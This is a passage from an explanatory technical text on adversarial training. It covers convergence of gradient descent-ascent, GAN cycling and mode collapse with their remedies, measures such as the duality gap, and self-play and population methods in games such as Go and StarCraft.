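However, a developer usually deploys the final network, which theorists call the last iterate. Averaging the weights of all the networks from a run is no substitute, because the argument for averages holds only for convex costs, which neural networks generally do not have, as Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning*. For example, the cost (*x*² − 1)² is 0 at both *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, but it is 1 at their average, *x* = 0. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*,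 Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) simulated a non-convex game in which the running average settled at a point where the gradient was not zero, so at least one player could still have improved.

Theorists have therefore looked for methods whose last iterate converges. In a matrix game, where each player has a finite list of moves, optimistic methods with exact gradients reduce the error by a fixed fraction per step, though the fraction depends on the game. Gradients in machine learning are noisy because developers estimate them from small batches of data, and this noise can make both extragradient and optimistic methods unstable. Anchored gradient descent-ascent handles noise better. It adds a pull towards the starting point to each step, and this pull weakens over time.

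*An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Surina, Suggala and colleagues, 2026) settled how fast this method converges with exact gradients. The paper proves that in smooth convex-concave games, the squared length of the gradient at the last iterate falls at least as fast as 1/*t* after *t* steps, while earlier work had shown only slower rates. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof on its own and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

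The last iterate does worse when each player sees only the payoffs of the moves it has made. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that the last iterate's error then cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than *T*^(−1/4), while the error of the average can shrink as *T*^(−1/2). At these rates, cutting the error tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds for the last iterate and 100 times as many for the average. This happens because when one player gets close to its equilibrium strategy, all the other player's moves earn nearly the same, so that player learns little from its payoffs.

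Observing the opponent's actions removes this limitation. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) obtained the faster rate for the last iterate in this setting, and *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) matched the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. All these guarantees are for matrix games or convex-concave payoffs, so they do not cover two neural networks trained against each other.

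### Damping the cycle in a GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the GAN to one parameter per player. Every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs a single number *θ*, and the discriminator's score for an input is *ψ* times that input. With the Wasserstein form of the loss, the objective is *θψ*, the *xy* game. The original GAN loss also makes the players circle the same equilibrium.

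While the generator's output is away from the data at zero, the discriminator's slope pushes the output towards zero and keeps getting steeper. The slope is steepest when the output reaches zero, so the output overshoots, and the discriminator then has to reverse its slope. The game doesn't reward the discriminator for having a flat slope once the output matches the data.

Earlier work had shown that ordinary GAN training converges from a nearby start when the real and generated distributions are both spread out enough to have densities. Images instead lie close to thin surfaces, so the one-parameter example is more relevant. The Wasserstein GAN does not fix this problem. Its critic supplies a useful gradient far from the data, but the critic's best slope jumps from one extreme to the other whenever the generator's output crosses zero, and a critic that makes a fixed number of updates per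 generator step cannot adjust fast enough.

Mescheder and colleagues proposed a gradient penalty that penalizes the discriminator for a steep slope at the real data. In the example, it subtracts (*γ*/2)*ψ*² from the discriminator's objective, where *γ* sets the strength. In the *xy* game's notation, the update for *y* becomes *y* ← *y* + *h*(*x* − *γy*). For very small steps, the squared distance then falls at a rate of 2*γy*², much as friction slows a pendulum. The penalty is zero at the equilibrium, so it doesn't move the solution. With *γ* below 2, the squared distance is multiplied in the long run by 1 − *γh* + *h*² per step, so training converges if *h* is smaller than *γ*. At *γ* = 2, the rotation near the equilibrium disappears.

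For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues proved that the penalty makes training converge when it starts close enough to an equilibrium, the learning rate is small, and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. They proved the same for a penalty on generated images. R3GAN uses both penalties.

In experiments, GANs without a penalty quickly collapsed when trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes or on large images of faces, while a penalty on real images made training stable. But a popular variant of the Wasserstein GAN, which penalizes slopes other than 1, works well in practice even though it fails to converge in a one-parameter example. Local convergence in a toy game is therefore an imperfect guide to which methods will succeed.

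### Games with nowhere to settle

Training cannot converge to an equilibrium if the game has none. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) gives an example of such a game, in which the data are normally distributed with a standard deviation *σ* greater than 1. The generator is a linear function of standard normal noise, and a cap on its weights, like those developers use to stabilize training, limits the standard deviation of its outputs to at most 1.

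The generator does best when it centres its outputs on the data with a spread of 1. The optimal discriminator then gives higher scores to points further from the centre, since those are more common in the real data than in the generator's outputs. Against that discriminator, the generator gains by shifting all its outputs to one side, so the pair is not an equilibrium. No other pair can be one, because an equilibrium has to combine the best generator with its optimal discriminator.

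The theorem covers the original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator and some Wasserstein GANs. It depends on how the data differ from what the generator can produce, and the Wasserstein versions do have an equilibrium if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce. An equilibrium also exists whenever the generator can reproduce the data exactly, but a generator that exactly reproduces a finite training set has only memorized it.

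Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three standard GANs on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. The generator's loss fell rapidly in all six cases, and the images lost their quality completely. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss this way, so the networks had been producing good images without reaching one. The images stayed good only while the discriminator kept training too. The language-model students in the last section behaved the same way when researchers froze their critic.

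Other games have critical points, where both gradients are zero, but none is a good place to stop. In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher (2020) built a two-player game with a single critical point, and both players improve by moving away from it in any direction. The players' interaction is zero-sum, but each also has a loss of its own that grows without limit as its parameters do.

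Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only at critical points and avoids strict maxima. In a game whose only critical points are strict maxima, every reasonable algorithm must either cycle or diverge to infinite loss. Ordinary training on a single loss that grows without limit in every direction cannot face this problem, because such a loss always has a minimum. Letcher also built a strictly zero-sum game in which many existing methods, including extragradient and optimistic ones, cycle at small learning rates.

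Hsieh and colleagues showed that a tiny change to the *xy* game is enough to make these methods cycle. They added *ε*(*y*²/2 − *y*⁴/4) to the payoff, for small *ε*. Over one turn, this term pushes the players outward when they are near the centre and inward when they are far from it. These effects balance at a distance of about √(4/3), or 1.15, and the players are drawn into a cycle there. Extragradient is drawn into the cycle too, because its inward pull per step is proportional to *h*², where *h* is the step size, while the new term's outward push is proportional to *εh*. The push is therefore stronger once *h* falls below *ε*.

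The theorem assumes noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink over time. In another example, an unstable cycle surrounds a good solution and repels players that approach from outside.

Training can cycle even when each player's own problem is easy. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, proved this for a common definition of easy, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which ensures that gradient steps against a frozen opponent quickly reach a best response. Mourrat's game satisfies the condition for both players and has one equilibrium. The players converge to it if they start close enough, but from a region of other starting points they circle it forever. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, though Mourrat expects the result to hold for ordinary ones. Versions of descent-ascent in which one player learns much faster than the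 other do converge under this condition.

Letcher and Hsieh et al. leave open whether such cycles arise in GANs of realistic size. Their examples rule out a general guarantee of convergence but do not show that cycling is the main cause of failure in practice.

### How hard the search is

In opposed training, even an approximate stationary point can be out of reach. This is a pair of strategies at which neither player's gradient indicates a possible improvement larger than a small number *ε*. A developer training one network on one loss, by contrast, can find such a point with a number of gradient computations proportional to 1/*ε*².

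Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that, with two opposed players, the number of gradient queries needed to find an approximate local solution can grow exponentially. Their proof needed joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits the other's. A generator's weights do not normally restrict its discriminator's, so the proof did not cover the ordinary case, which stayed open for five years.

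*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard even when neither player's choice limits the other's options. A fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in the class PPAD, including finding Nash equilibria in general two-player games, for which no fast algorithm is known. The paper links this difficulty to cycling. Descent-ascent has no quantity that always falls as it runs, as the loss does in gradient descent on a single objective, so nothing prevents it from returning to points it has already visited.

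Three months later, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved a hardness result that does not rely on unproved assumptions about PPAD. Any algorithm that can only query the payoff's value and gradient at chosen points needs, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in the number of parameters, even with unlimited computation between queries.

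Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that the problem stays PPAD-hard even when the payoff is a quadratic polynomial. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that even when each player controls only a single number between 0 and 1, any deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to at least 1/√*ε* to reach accuracy *ε*. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy roughly triples that minimum. They also proved this case hard for CLS, a smaller class than PPAD.

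These are worst-case results, and the payoffs in the proofs are artificial. Some families of games may be much easier, as the convergence proof for very wide two-layer networks shows. But a developer cannot rely on a general method to reach an equilibrium, so a claim that two networks have reached one needs evidence from those networks.

### What to measure instead of the loss

Loss curves do not show whether opposed training is settling, though in ordinary training a falling loss means progress. In the alternating *xy* game, started from (0.5, 0), the payoff swings between about −0.12 and 0.13. It passes through zero, its equilibrium value, four times per cycle, but the players get no closer to the equilibrium. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) explains that GAN loss curves are not very informative because each player can undo the other's progress. A single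 value can be just as ambiguous. A perfect generator gets a payoff of −log 4 against the best discriminator, but so does any generator against a discriminator that always answers 1/2.

The same paper proposes monitoring the duality gap. For a generator *G* and a discriminator *D* with payoff *V*, it is

max over *D′* of *V(D′, G)* − min over *G′* of *V(D, G′)*.

The gap is the difference between the results the two networks get when each faces its worst possible opponent. It is the same as the Nash gap, so it is never negative and reaches zero only at an equilibrium. In the *xy* game, with both numbers limited to the range −1 to 1, the gap is |*x*| + |*y*|. It stays between 0.5 and about 0.73 forever for the circling players, and falls to zero under extragradient.

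The gap also limits how far the generated data can be from the real data. Against the best discriminator, the generator's payoff is −log 4 + 2 JSD, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. If a generator matches the data exactly, no discriminator can raise the payoff above −log 4. When the generator's design allows such a match, the gap is therefore at least 2 JSD, so a gap near zero means that the two distributions nearly coincide.

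Computing the gap exactly is NP-hard, as *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes, because it requires finding the best possible opponent for each player. Developers can estimate the gap by freezing each network in turn and training an opponent against it. As with exploitability, this gives only a lower bound, so a small estimate may just mean that the search for an opponent was weak. Vanishing gradients can cause a weak search, and small random changes to the networks beforehand make this less likely. Cross-play is a check that takes less compute. It tests checkpoints of one player against earlier and later checkpoints of the other, and researchers have used it in debate training.

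Another weakness of the duality gap is that it can never reach zero in GANs without a Nash equilibrium, however good the images are. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) therefore measures distance from a looser kind of equilibrium proposed by Farnia and Ozdaglar. In this equilibrium, the discriminator may adjust in response to the generator's move, with a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the best generator of a Wasserstein GAN always forms an equilibrium of this kind.

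## Why a generator can win with only a few kinds of output

A GAN's outputs can also cycle, as two-number games do. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained a simple GAN on points on a plane that formed eight tight clusters around a circle. A good generator would put an eighth of its outputs in each cluster, but this one put nearly all of them in one. Once the discriminator had learned to reject that cluster, the outputs moved to another. They kept moving around the circle and never spread out.

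Mode collapse occurs when a trained generator produces only a few kinds of output. A mode is one kind of example in the data, such as the digit 7 in a set of handwritten digits. According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, a generator may make many images with the same colours or many views of the same dog. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, observed that collapse tends to happen within about a dozen training batches, often after the discriminator overshoots.

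### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

The generator's part of the GAN objective, E[log(1 − *D(G(z))*)], is an average over its outputs. While the discriminator stays fixed, each output contributes to this average independently of the others, so the generator does best by moving every output to whichever image scores highest. Hasegawa-Johnson (2020) points out in *Lecture 23* that the generator should then produce the same image whatever noise it receives.

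If all outputs are in the first of the eight clusters, that cluster has probability 1/8 in the real data and 1 in the generated data. The optimal discriminator scores it (1/8)/(1/8 + 1) = 1/9 and gives each of the seven empty clusters a score of 1. The generator does best by leaving the first cluster. Moving everything to the second cluster is as good as spreading out over all seven, so nothing in the objective favours spreading. After the move, the second cluster's optimal score falls to 1/9 and the first cluster's rises to 1, so the generator can gain by moving back.

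The outcome depends on which player moves first. In min over *G*, max over *D*, the generator moves first and the discriminator replies. The generator minimizes the payoff, so it does much worse by sitting on one cluster, for a payoff of about −0.39, than by covering all eight, for −log 4, or about −1.39. In the reverse order, the generator replies to a fixed discriminator and can do its best by producing a single point. With unlimited networks, the minimax theorem holds and both orders have the same value, −log 4. But to guarantee that value when it moves first, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, which makes every generator a best reply, including a collapsed one. Similarly, in matching pennies, always showing heads is a best reply to a coin flip.

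Gradient descent-ascent does not enforce either the min-max or the max-min order. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* says that developers hope it will behave like min-max, but that it often behaves like max-min. Metz and colleagues describe each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse towards a single point.

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem to a discriminator that scores one image at a time. The gradient for each output does not depend on the other outputs, so it cannot push them apart. Once the outputs have become identical, they all receive the same gradient and move together. Adversarial training therefore rewards whatever the current opponent fails to penalize, and a discriminator that scores images separately penalizes repetition only after more training. Attackers trained against language models similarly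 narrow to whichever attacks currently work.

The choice of loss seems to matter less. The non-saturating loss penalizes missing modes only lightly, but the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that GANs also collapse when they approximately minimize KL(*p_data*‖*p_g*), which penalizes missing modes heavily.

### What a discriminator of limited size cannot detect

Hasegawa-Johnson advises training the discriminator to convergence before each generator update. This would weaken the generator's gradient, and it would not guarantee variety, because a fully trained discriminator is still a network of limited size. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved how much such a network can miss in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*.

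If a generator produces only a fixed set of about *p*/*ε*² images drawn at random from the real distribution, each equally often, then with high probability no discriminator with *p* parameters can do more than *ε* better than guessing. The size of the set is given without constants and logarithmic factors. This result assumes that the payoff is bounded and changes smoothly with the discriminator's parameters.

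The proof resembles the reasoning behind opinion polls. For one fixed discriminator, the average score over a large random sample is close to the average over the whole distribution. Networks with *p* parameters behave, up to a small tolerance, like a finite list of networks, and a sample of size roughly proportional to *p* is large enough for the averages to be close for every network on the list at once. More real images do not help, because the discriminator's size is the limit.

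A generator that produces only a finite list of images can form a near-equilibrium with a discriminator that always answers 1/2, since neither player can gain more than *ε* by switching strategies. Yet Arora and colleagues showed that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a Gaussian distribution and any finite sample from it is at its maximum. The duality gap limits this mismatch only if its maximum is taken over all possible discriminators. When it is measured with networks of limited size, the gap can be close to zero even for this generator.

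The theorem does not by itself predict severe collapse. With a million-parameter discriminator and an *ε* of 0.1, the generator's list would contain about 100 million images, which would satisfy most users. The theorem shows that a generator could win with such a list, but not that training produces one that does. Arora and colleagues add that if human vision also works like a network of moderate size, the generator's images could look realistic to people too. An overseer inspecting samples would then be no better able than the discriminator to notice that most of the distribution is missing.

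### Estimating variety with the birthday paradox

In a room of 23 people, there is a more than even chance that two share a birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays. In general, a random sample of about √*N* items from *N* equally likely ones will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used this to estimate a generator's support, the number of distinct images it can produce. They generated a batch of *s* images, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those by eye for near-duplicates. If at least half of such batches contain a duplicate, the support is probably no larger than about *s*².

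"Do GANs Learn the Distribution? Some Theory and Empirics" estimates how many distinct faces a GAN can produce by finding how large a batch must be to have about an even chance of containing two near-identical faces. Squaring that batch size gives a rough upper limit on the number of distinct faces. The GANs were trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. DCGAN, an early and widely used convolutional design, needed batches of about 400, which implies fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. This limit is generous, since 160,000 equally likely faces would need a slightly larger batch. The generator was therefore less varied than its training set, though it had not simply memorized it. ALI, a GAN that also trains a network to map images back to noise, needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million faces, five times the training set but far fewer than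 the faces people could have.

Arora and colleagues proposed training a small mixture of generators against a mixture of discriminators, which brings the game closer to one with mixed strategies. On small photographs, a mixture of five raised a standard quality score from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN with five times the parameters reached 7.34. But in the birthday test on faces, a mixture of three needed a batch of about 400 images to make a duplicate likely, the same as plain DCGAN.

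The variety also differed between kinds of image. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, produced duplicates in batches of 500 aeroplanes and in batches of only 50 cars. These batch sizes imply that it could produce up to 250,000 different aeroplanes and up to 2,500 different cars, although CIFAR-10 has 6,000 photographs of each.

The test can mislead when some outputs are more likely than others. If a generator produced one image 10 percent of the time, batches of 20 would often contain duplicates even if it could produce millions of other images. Arora and Zhang would count that as a failure too. They also found that DCGAN's estimated support grew roughly in proportion to the size of its discriminator before levelling off, consistent with the theorem, but they call this test crude.

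### Making narrow output costly

Training pushes a generator to cover the data only if the discriminator can detect what is missing. Unrolling adds a simulation of the next few discriminator updates to the generator's objective before each generator update, and the gradient passes through the simulation. If the outputs crowd together, the simulated discriminator lowers their scores, so the gradient discourages crowding before it happens. Giving the real discriminator extra updates does not have this effect, because the generator's gradient still treats the updated discriminator as fixed.

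With ten simulated steps, Metz and colleagues' generator spread over all eight clusters. On CIFAR-10, images from GANs with and without unrolling looked equally good. But when the researchers searched for the noise that best reproduced each training image, the generator with ten steps came closest for 61 percent of the images, and the one without unrolling for less than 1 percent. The computation needed for each training step grows linearly with the number of simulated steps.

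Minibatch discrimination, which Salimans and colleagues introduced, instead uses an added layer to give the discriminator a measure of how close each image's features are to those of the rest of the batch. This helps the discriminator detect batches of near-copies. Karras and colleagues simplified the measure to a single number, the average standard deviation of the features across the batch. On faces, their version reduced the distance between real and generated image patches from 8.07 to 7.04 on one metric, while the original method increased it to 9.84.

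*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) introduced packing, in which the discriminator judges two or more images together, all real or all generated. Two real points from the eight-cluster data share a cluster one time in eight, while two points from a generator that has collapsed onto one cluster always do. Packing changes the generator's best reply even when the discriminator is fixed, because repeating the best single image no longer gives the best pair. On the eight-cluster data, packing two samples raised the average number of clusters covered from 6.3 to 7.9. Minibatch discrimination lowered the average to 4.3, but it helped about as much as packing on a grid of 25 clusters.

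Lin and colleagues also repeated the birthday test on faces with four sizes of discriminator. Depending on the discriminator's size, 42 to 100 percent of DCGAN's batches of 1,024 images contained near-duplicates, compared with 0 to 33 percent with packing, where the discriminator judged images in pairs. Each rate comes from only 20 batches, and DCGAN's rate did not fall steadily as the discriminator grew, so the difference between DCGAN and packing is more reliable than any single rate.

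### Comparing each fake with a real image

A paired loss changes the payoff itself. In *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed scoring generated images relative to real ones. In the paired form, the generator minimizes and the discriminator maximizes

E[−log(1 + e^(*D(G(z))* − *D(x)*))],

where *D* can be any number and each generated image *G(z)* is matched with a real image *x*.

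*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) explains the benefit with two real points, A and B, and two generated points. Suppose both generated points are on A and the discriminator is always optimal. To cover the data, one generated point must move to B, and on the way it matches neither real point. The table gives the generator's loss, where lower is better.

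| Position of the generated points | Standard loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| One on A, one in between | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| One on A, one on B | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Under the standard loss, moving outputs from A to another real point first raises the generator's loss, so the generator is stuck on A even against a perfect discriminator. For *n* real points, the standard loss has *nⁿ* − *n*! such traps, or about 16.7 million for eight points. The paired loss has none, because the same move never raises the generator's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof avoids the traps because it shifts probability directly, without moving outputs through the space between points.

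In an experiment with two clusters, training with the standard loss got stuck, and the discriminator's scores matched those predicted for the trap. Training with the paired loss escaped about three times faster. On CIFAR-10, the paired loss improved the FID from 49.13 to 33.79 in a plain network, but only from 28.07 to 27.16 when the discriminator used spectral normalization, which limits its steepness. The traps may therefore matter less in GANs that developers have already stabilized.

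Gradient steps may not reach a good solution even when the loss has no traps. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the paired loss does not always converge without a gradient penalty. In their experiments, training diverged with either loss when they penalized steep discriminator gradients only on real images. Training was stable when they penalized them on both real and generated images, and the paired loss then covered more modes than the other loss. *GAS* (2025), a method for speeding up diffusion models, uses their version of the loss.

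### Counting modes

To compare remedies, researchers often stack three random handwritten digits as the colour channels of one image. This gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 kinds of image, and researchers can use a separate classifier to count how many kinds a generator produces.

| Remedy | Networks | Kinds without it | Kinds with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling, 10 steps | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 31 | 327 | Metz and colleagues |
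| Unrolling, 10 steps | Discriminator half the generator's size | 628 | 817 | Metz and colleagues |
| Minibatch discrimination | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 79 | 264 | Lin and colleagues |
| Minibatch discrimination | DCGAN | 79 | 25 | Lin and colleagues |
| Standard deviation across the batch | Small progressive GAN | 857 | 881 | Karras and colleagues, quoted by Huang and colleagues |
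| Packing, 2 images | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 79 | 485 | Lin and colleagues |
| Packing, 2 images | DCGAN | 79 | 1,000 | Lin and colleagues |
| Paired loss | Small network with both gradient penalties | 693 | 1,000 | Huang and colleagues |

The starting points range from 31 to 857, so only the two counts within a row are comparable. The evidence is strongest for packing, because DCGAN with packing covered all 1,000 kinds in each of ten runs and the discriminator gained almost no parameters. Minibatch discrimination helped with one pair of networks and hurt with another, and Lin and colleagues consider it very sensitive to the set-up.

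Most of these experiments deliberately use small networks. Metz and colleagues found that GANs of reasonable size produced all 1,000 kinds of output without any remedy, and that unrolling helped most when the discriminator was weakest.

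## Self-play in games and the difference between beating an opponent and being strong

In self-play, a single model plays both sides of a game or plays against earlier copies of itself, whereas a GAN sets two different networks against each other. Samuel's checkers program learned through self-play in the 1950s, and the leading Go programs do so today. Some of self-play's greatest successes have been in Go, but a Go program can outplay the best humans and still lose to a weak opponent trained specifically against it.

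### How self-play sets its own difficulty

The loop starts with the current model, searches for a change that beats it, makes the changed model the new opponent, and repeats. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why this teaches more than a fixed opponent does. They use the Elo model, which chess and Go players use for ratings. It puts the probability of winning at

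*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* · (rating difference))),

where *α* is a positive constant. A small rise in the learner's rating increases *P* in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*). This factor is 0.25 against an equal opponent and about 0.01 against an opponent that the learner already beats 99 percent of the time, so the learning signal is 25 times weaker. It is just as weak against an opponent that wins 99 percent of the time. A copy of the learner wins about half the games, so the signal stays near its maximum however strong the learner gets. Self-play is therefore an automatic curriculum, a series of tasks whose difficulty rises with the learner's ability.

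The strongest case for the method is DeepMind's AlphaZero program. Its neural network has two outputs, one that suggests moves and one that estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search uses both outputs to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. After each game, training adjusts the first output to imitate the search's choices and the second to predict who won. The improved network then guides a better search in the next round of games.

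AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in 2018 that it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then a leading chess program. It won 91 percent of its games against the shogi program Elmo, and 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught Go program.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, uses the same method with refinements. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo was already beating the program ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. All these results come from opponents outside the training loop, so they show that self-play produced real strength.

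### When every step is a win and nothing improves

The loop is based on the assumption that a model that beats its predecessor is also better in general. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the learner plays rock, the search finds paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first.

A learner can even beat many recent versions of itself without improving. In the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues use as their main example, each agent is a point (*v*₁, *v*₂) in a disc, and its payoff against a point (*w*₁, *w*₂) is *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁. The game combines two copies of the *xy* game, in which gradient descent-ascent circles the equilibrium. The equilibrium of the disc game is the agent at the centre, which ties with everyone. An agent on the rim beats every other rim agent that lies less than half a turn counterclockwise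 from it. If the learner moves 10 degrees clockwise along the rim at each step, it beats each of its last 17 versions but loses to older ones, and after 36 steps it is back where it started. Gradient training against a copy of itself pushes the learner clockwise.

Most games lie between these examples and a pure contest of ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents such as neural networks is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating *f*, which is its average payoff against the whole set of agents, and the payoff of *v* against *w* is *f(v)* − *f(w)*. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the transitive part, and in it each agent's wins and losses cancel out when averaged over all opponents.

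An example with three invented agents shows how the parts interact. Agent A beats B in 90 percent of games, B beats C in 90 percent, and C beats A in 60 percent. If the payoff is the win rate minus one half, the average payoffs, counting a tie against oneself, are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. The cyclic part adds 0.3 to the winner's payoff in each of the three matchups. Self-play that starts at C and always moves to an agent that beats the current one goes to B, then to A, and then back to C. The last step beats the current opponent but moves from the agent with the highest average payoff to the one with the lowest.

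### How cyclic real games are

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because mediocre strategies form very many cycles, while very weak and very strong ones form few.

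"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles of strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first, exist in any game long enough for players to exchange messages through their moves. In the proof, each strategy uses its opening moves to encode its own number and reads the opponent's number from theirs. It then looks up both numbers in a fixed table that specifies the winner, and plays to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. In tic-tac-toe, players can exchange 5.58 bits before the result is settled, which is enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. In Go, each player can place stones on its own half of the board in more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different orders without affecting the other half, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play these strategies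 to win, so the proof establishes that large cycles exist at intermediate levels of skill, but not that cycles shrink near the best play.

The evidence for the tip is experimental. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 players and had them play each other. Most were search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. The researchers then computed a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, removed the strategies it used, and repeated this with the remaining strategies until none were left. The number of strategies removed in each round measures the width of the spinning top at that level. In real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board, these groups of strategies were largest in the middle and shrank towards both ends. In Colonel Blotto, an abstract game about dividing resources between battlefields, the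 groups kept growing with skill.

Czarnecki and colleagues used the same players to test how many opponents a learner needs. They started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. In almost all games, training reached the strongest strategy once the population exceeded a critical size, which differed between games. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling.

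These players were programs that search for good moves, plus some that search for bad ones, so the experiments could not include a player trained to exploit one strong opponent. Such a player might be poor at everything else. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that a learning algorithm may find very weak strategies that happen to beat the required opponent, and that algorithms may be more prone to cycles than people are.

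### Training against a population

Self-play can cycle because the learner has to beat only its latest version. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, trains each new agent against an even mixture of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the first agent plays rock and the second plays paper. The third also plays paper, because paper beats rock and ties with itself. Scissors becomes a good reply only after paper has become common. Over many rounds, each move's share approaches one third, which is the equilibrium. As with gradient methods on the *xy* game, the average converges even though the latest agent keeps changing.

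An exact best reply to past play is not enough to keep regret low when the number of possible moves is huge. Regret is the shortfall from the best fixed move in hindsight. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers games whose moves are whole pieces of text, so the number of moves *N* grows exponentially with the length of the text. The paper cites an earlier result that an efficient algorithm with access only to the best reply to past play cannot in general avoid regret that grows with √*N*. If random noise perturbs the payoffs before each best reply, regret after *T* rounds grows only with √(*T* ln *N*).

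Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mixture more carefully. The method keeps a population of agents and a table of how each performs against every other. In the version that Balduzzi and colleagues call the response to the Nash, each round has three steps:

1. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the table, which gives each agent a weight.
2. Train a new agent against opponents drawn with those weights.
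3. Add the new agent to the population and fill in its row of the table.

One method trains each new agent against the equilibrium mixture of earlier agents. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, it finds paper, then scissors, and then stops because no move beats an even mixture of all three. In a purely transitive game, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the best agent, so the method reduces to self-play.

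Stopping training once the population contains an equilibrium can leave much of a game unexplored. In the disc game, some mixture of any three agents that beat each other in a cycle is already an equilibrium, even if they win by tiny margins. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed a variant that trains each agent in the equilibrium only against those it already beats or ties with, so that it gets better at exploiting them. Training agents against opponents they lose to would make the population less varied, because rock, for example, would become more like scissors if trained against paper.

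The researchers compared the methods on a version of Blotto in which two players each divide 10 coins among three areas, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. At equal training budgets, the new variant did best, fictitious play and the standard equilibrium method were about equal, and self-play was worst. But self-play produces a single agent, while the other methods produce populations. When they kept every agent from the self-play run, that population slightly beat fictitious play and the standard equilibrium method in Blotto, though it was still the weakest in a second game. Some of the benefit of population methods may therefore come from keeping old agents.

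The best-known population is AlphaStar's league, which DeepMind used to train programs for the video game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described it in 2019. The league contained three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, which were to become the final players, trained against themselves and against past versions of every agent in the league.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents in order to find their weaknesses. They did not need to be good against anyone else.
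- League exploiters trained against the whole league and looked for weaknesses that all its members shared.

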